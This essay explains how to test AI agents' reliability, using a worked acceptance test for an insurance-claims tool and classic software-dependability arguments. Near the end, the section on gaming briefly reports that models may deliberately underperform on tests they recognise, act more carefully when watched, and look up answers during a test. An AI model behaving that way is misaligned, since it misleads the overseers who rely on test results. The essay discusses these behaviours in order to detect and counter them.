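A plain count of failures gives a misspelt name the same weight as a wrongly refused claim. Rabanser and colleagues weight each violation of an agent's rules at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to its severity, then multiply the rate of violations by their average weight. This is better than a plain count, but it can still hide a serious problem, because four minor violations in 100 tasks and one major violation in 100 both score 0.01. The researchers therefore keep safety out of their overall reliability score and recommend treating it as a strict limit. An insurer can do this by setting a separate maximum for the tool's most serious errors.

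A tool's confidence matters because staff can use it to decide which answers to check. A tool is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. But a tool that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated and still gives staff no help in choosing what to check. So testers should also take pairs of one right and one wrong answer and see how often the tool was more confident in the right one. A score of 50% is no better than chance. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, recent models were better calibrated than older ones, but on open-ended tasks their confidence was not noticeably better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

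### Long tasks

An agent that completes a task in many steps needs a very low failure rate at each step. If every step has to succeed and failures are independent, the agent's chance of finishing is the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.95% | 99.5% | 95% |

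To finish a 100-step task 95% of the time, the agent needs a success rate of 0.95^(1/100) per step, or about 99.95%.

Real agents can do better than this because they sometimes notice and correct their mistakes. If an agent with a 99% success rate per step repaired half of its failed steps, it would finish 61% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. Agents can also do worse if an early mistake makes later ones more likely. In their response to NIST, the Princeton researchers list the build-up of errors over long sessions as a research priority, because current tests mostly measure single tasks.

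The safest approach is to test whole tasks. Sixty complete tasks without a failure support a 95% success rate whether or not the steps are independent.

### An acceptance test for insurance claims

Suppose a home insurer is considering a tool that assesses water damage claims of up to £5,000. The tool reads the file, recommends paying or refusing, suggests an amount and gives a confidence level. The insurer wants it to settle simple claims without human review.

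The insurer defines an error as a wrong decision or an amount that is off by more than £100. An error is serious if the tool refuses a valid claim or is off by more than £1,000. The insurer then draws 1,200 of last year's claims at random, and a panel of senior adjusters agrees on the right answer to each. Twelve ordinary adjusters, whose work the tool would take over, judge 100 claims each. Three months later they judge 200 of the 1,200 again, without knowing that they have seen them before.

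The tool assesses those 200 claims twice and every other claim once. It also assesses 300 claims that staff have rewritten in the way customers talk. The insurer sets all the thresholds before seeing any results.

| Requirement | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in 1,200 claims | At most 6, for an upper bound below 1% | 4 (upper bound 0.76%): pass |
| All errors in 1,200 claims | Fewer than the adjusters | 54, adjusters 84: pass |
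| Same decision the second time, 200 claims | At least as often as the adjusters | 194, adjusters 178: pass |
| Decision changed by rewording, 300 claims | At most 15 | 27: fail |
| Right when at least 95% confident | At least 95% of the time | 882 of 900 (98%): pass |

The adjusters made 11 serious errors, so they would have failed the first requirement. The insurer set a fixed limit for that requirement because a customer whose valid claim it refuses may never complain. The tool's overall error rate was 4.5% and the adjusters' was 7.0%. That difference of 2.5 percentage points is larger than its margin of error, about 1.9 points.

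The tool's confidence was also useful for finding its errors. It was less than 95% confident about 300 claims, and these contained 36 of its 54 errors. By checking just these claims, a quarter of the total, staff could catch two thirds of the errors.

But the tool fails on rewording. The insurer finds that 18 of the 27 changed decisions involve the word "flooded". Customers say the kitchen flooded when a pipe has burst. The policy covers burst pipes but excludes floods from outside, and the tool sometimes applied that exclusion to burst pipes. This problem hardly showed in the original files because call-centre staff had written them up in the policy's terms. Under the new system, customers will type their own descriptions, so last year's files were not a fair sample of the tool's future work.

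The insurer therefore doesn't let the tool settle claims. For three months, the tool only drafts recommendations for adjusters, while the insurer adds a question to the form about where the water came from and collects another 1,200 claims in customers' own words. The panel judges these claims without seeing the tool's drafts, which might influence the panel.

The insurer then repeats the whole test on the new claims. This time the tool makes 3 serious errors, and rewording changes 9 of 300 decisions. It again meets the other thresholds. The insurer lets the tool pay claims by itself when its confidence is at least 95%. An adjuster decides the rest, including every claim the tool would refuse.

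Each week, staff check 50 randomly chosen payments that the tool made alone. If they find no serious errors in a year, the 2,600 checks will support an upper bound of about 0.12% on the rate of serious errors in those payments. This bound applies only to the version tested, so after an update the insurer has to repeat the test before it lets the new version pay claims.

### Failure rates too low to test

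The same method can't support a limit of one serious error in a million claims. The insurer would need 3 million claims without a serious error, and an expert would have to work out the right answer to each. At ten minutes per claim, that is 500,000 hours of work, or nearly 280 years for one person working full time.

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a single copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies.

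Finding and fixing bugs during the test doesn't solve the problem. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later one takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli extended this trend from an experiment on six programs. For one program, they calculated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

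Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what someone should believe after a perfect test. If they start with no knowledge of the system and it runs for t₀ hours without failing, then:

chance of running another t hours without failing = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without one is one in two, and the chance that it will run another 9,000 is one in ten. Someone who wants an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours first has to watch the system run for a billion hours without a failure, unless they already had good reasons to trust it.

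Butler and Finelli identified an exception for systems that act rarely but are quick to test. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could cover the equivalent of 10 billion hours of operation in 16 months. Many AI tools are like this. For example, a computer can run a year's insurance claims overnight. But the estimate doesn't include the time needed to check the answers.

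Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that the same numerical limit applies to all software. They agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests possible, but said the main doubts were now about whether the simulation and the answer key were right. If a panel's answer key is wrong about one claim in 200, a perfect tool will appear to fail 0.5% of the time, however many claims are tested.

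### What other evidence can add

A developer's past record can add a little evidence. Suppose a company has built eight similar systems and all of them met their targets. With no other information, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a chance of (8 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 90%, that the ninth will too. That is far too low for a system that could kill people, and it assumes the new system is similar to the old ones.

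Mathematical proof can give much stronger assurance about a small program with a precise specification. But a proof applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description can be wrong. Nobody can write a precise specification of a fair insurance decision, so proof is more useful for the simple software around a language model than for the model itself.

The design of the whole system can add much more. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting the most safety-critical functions in separate, simple parts and designing the system so that no single program has to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let anyone assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from something else.

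Suppose the insurer's tool suggests a large overpayment once in 200 claims, and a few lines of ordinary code that check for overpayments miss one in 1,000. If their failures are independent, an overpayment gets through once in 200,000 claims. Showing this by testing the whole system would take 600,000 cases without a failure, but testing the parts separately would take about 600 for the tool and 3,000 for the code. Testing them separately is enough only if their failures are independent. If the tool and the code both read the policy limit from the same faulty database, they will fail together.

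Skilled testers who try to make a tool fail can also learn more from each attempt than they would from a random case. In Kaur's invented example, testers would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If one attempt fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. An ordinary test for a harm that occurs in 0.1% of answers would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful answer to produce the same shift. Testers who could make any model fail 90% of the time would learn nothing about which kind they had, and real testers seldom know their success rates.

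Combining all this evidence justifies more confidence than testing alone, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it could close a gap of several powers of ten. Strigini notes in his 2025 slides, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, that expensive analyses supporting claims that accidents are very unlikely are often wrong. A company that says its AI agent fails once in a billion tasks should therefore have to explain how it could know this.

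### Stricter requirements for more autonomous tools

How much evidence a tool needs depends on whether a person checks its output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish between tools that help a person, who approves the output, and tools that act alone. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion, but when a customer-service agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer is affected immediately. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds in 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably in the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone.

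This is a sensible principle, and the insurer followed it by letting the tool draft decisions before it could pay claims. But the principle relies on the person noticing mistakes. If a tool is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer catches nine errors in ten, 1% of the final decisions will be wrong. If the reviewer catches only three in ten, 7% will be. Catching so few is realistic for some tasks, since about seven in ten people in Kim and colleagues' experiment accepted a chatbot's wrong answer even when its explanation contradicted itself. A standard for an assistant should therefore test the person and the tool together.

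Whether someone can undo a mistake also matters. The Princeton researchers consider undo mechanisms especially important for tools that act alone. An insurer can recover an overpayment more easily than it can compensate a family that spent the winter in a damp house after it wrongly refused their claim.

The amount of testing needed rises quickly with autonomy. For agents that run critical infrastructure alone, the Princeton researchers give a range of 99.9% to 99.999% success. Showing that level of reliability would take between 3,000 and 300,000 independent cases without a failure. An organisation that can't collect that many should keep a person in charge or limit what the agent can do.

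### Two objections to separate reliability tests

Some people think that reliability tests will become unnecessary as models improve, because a model that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that current models are far from always right, and will probably stay that way on tests because researchers keep making the tests harder.

Better models may make repeated runs unnecessary for some tasks, but they don't remove the need for other evidence of reliability. If a tool is right 99.9% of the time on every question, its answers will contradict each other in at most about 0.2% of repeated pairs, so measuring consistency separately would add little. Some current models may already be close to this on simple tasks. But somebody still has to show that the tool is right 99.9% of the time on the organisation's own cases, in customers' own words and after the latest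 update. The accuracy figure also doesn't measure how serious the remaining errors are, and they could be spelling mistakes or deleted databases.

Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable, for example in creative work. An agent that always takes the same steps may also handle unexpected obstacles badly, and training a model to be consistent could make it less likely to try new approaches. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest that users of their measures weight each one to suit the job or leave it out.

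That flexibility is reasonable, but a company whose tool does badly when questions are reworded could decide afterwards that rewording doesn't matter for its customers. Companies should have to choose and publish their measures before the test.

### How a published test can be gamed

Once people buy tools based on a test score, developers have a reason to improve the score without improving the tool. The simplest way is to train a model on the test questions. This can happen by accident, because developers collect training text from the web and published tests end up there. An agent with web access may also look up the answers during the test.

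Testers can keep the questions secret. Kelly and colleagues released only about 20% of the prompts in Humanity's First Exam, and NIST is setting up a voluntary programme that tests models in a closed environment on data their developers haven't seen. Rabanser and colleagues recommend tests that generate new versions of each task, with different names, formats and faults. A model can't pass these tests by memorising answers, though developers can still train it on the general pattern.

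A tool can also score well by leaving most decisions to people. If the insurer's tool sent every claim to an adjuster, it would make no serious errors and never change its decision. The standard must therefore set a minimum share of claims that the tool handles itself.

Repeated attempts are harder to spot. A tool that only just misses the standard has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a developer submits ten slightly different versions, each with an independent 5% chance, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Testers should use new cases for each attempt and publish the number of attempts with the result.

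Some models may behave differently when they detect a test. Kaur cites research showing that models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise, and a model could also be more careful during a test than at work. More test questions of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference. An insurer can reduce the risk by mixing test claims with real ones in the tool's daily work and checking a sample of its real decisions.

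If test questions are kept secret, outsiders can't find mistakes in them. Researchers could find the errors in τ-bench's airline tasks only because the tasks were public. A tester can publish the method and the thresholds immediately, and release each set of questions when a new set replaces it. Developers can then challenge wrong answers without seeing the questions their next model will be tested on.
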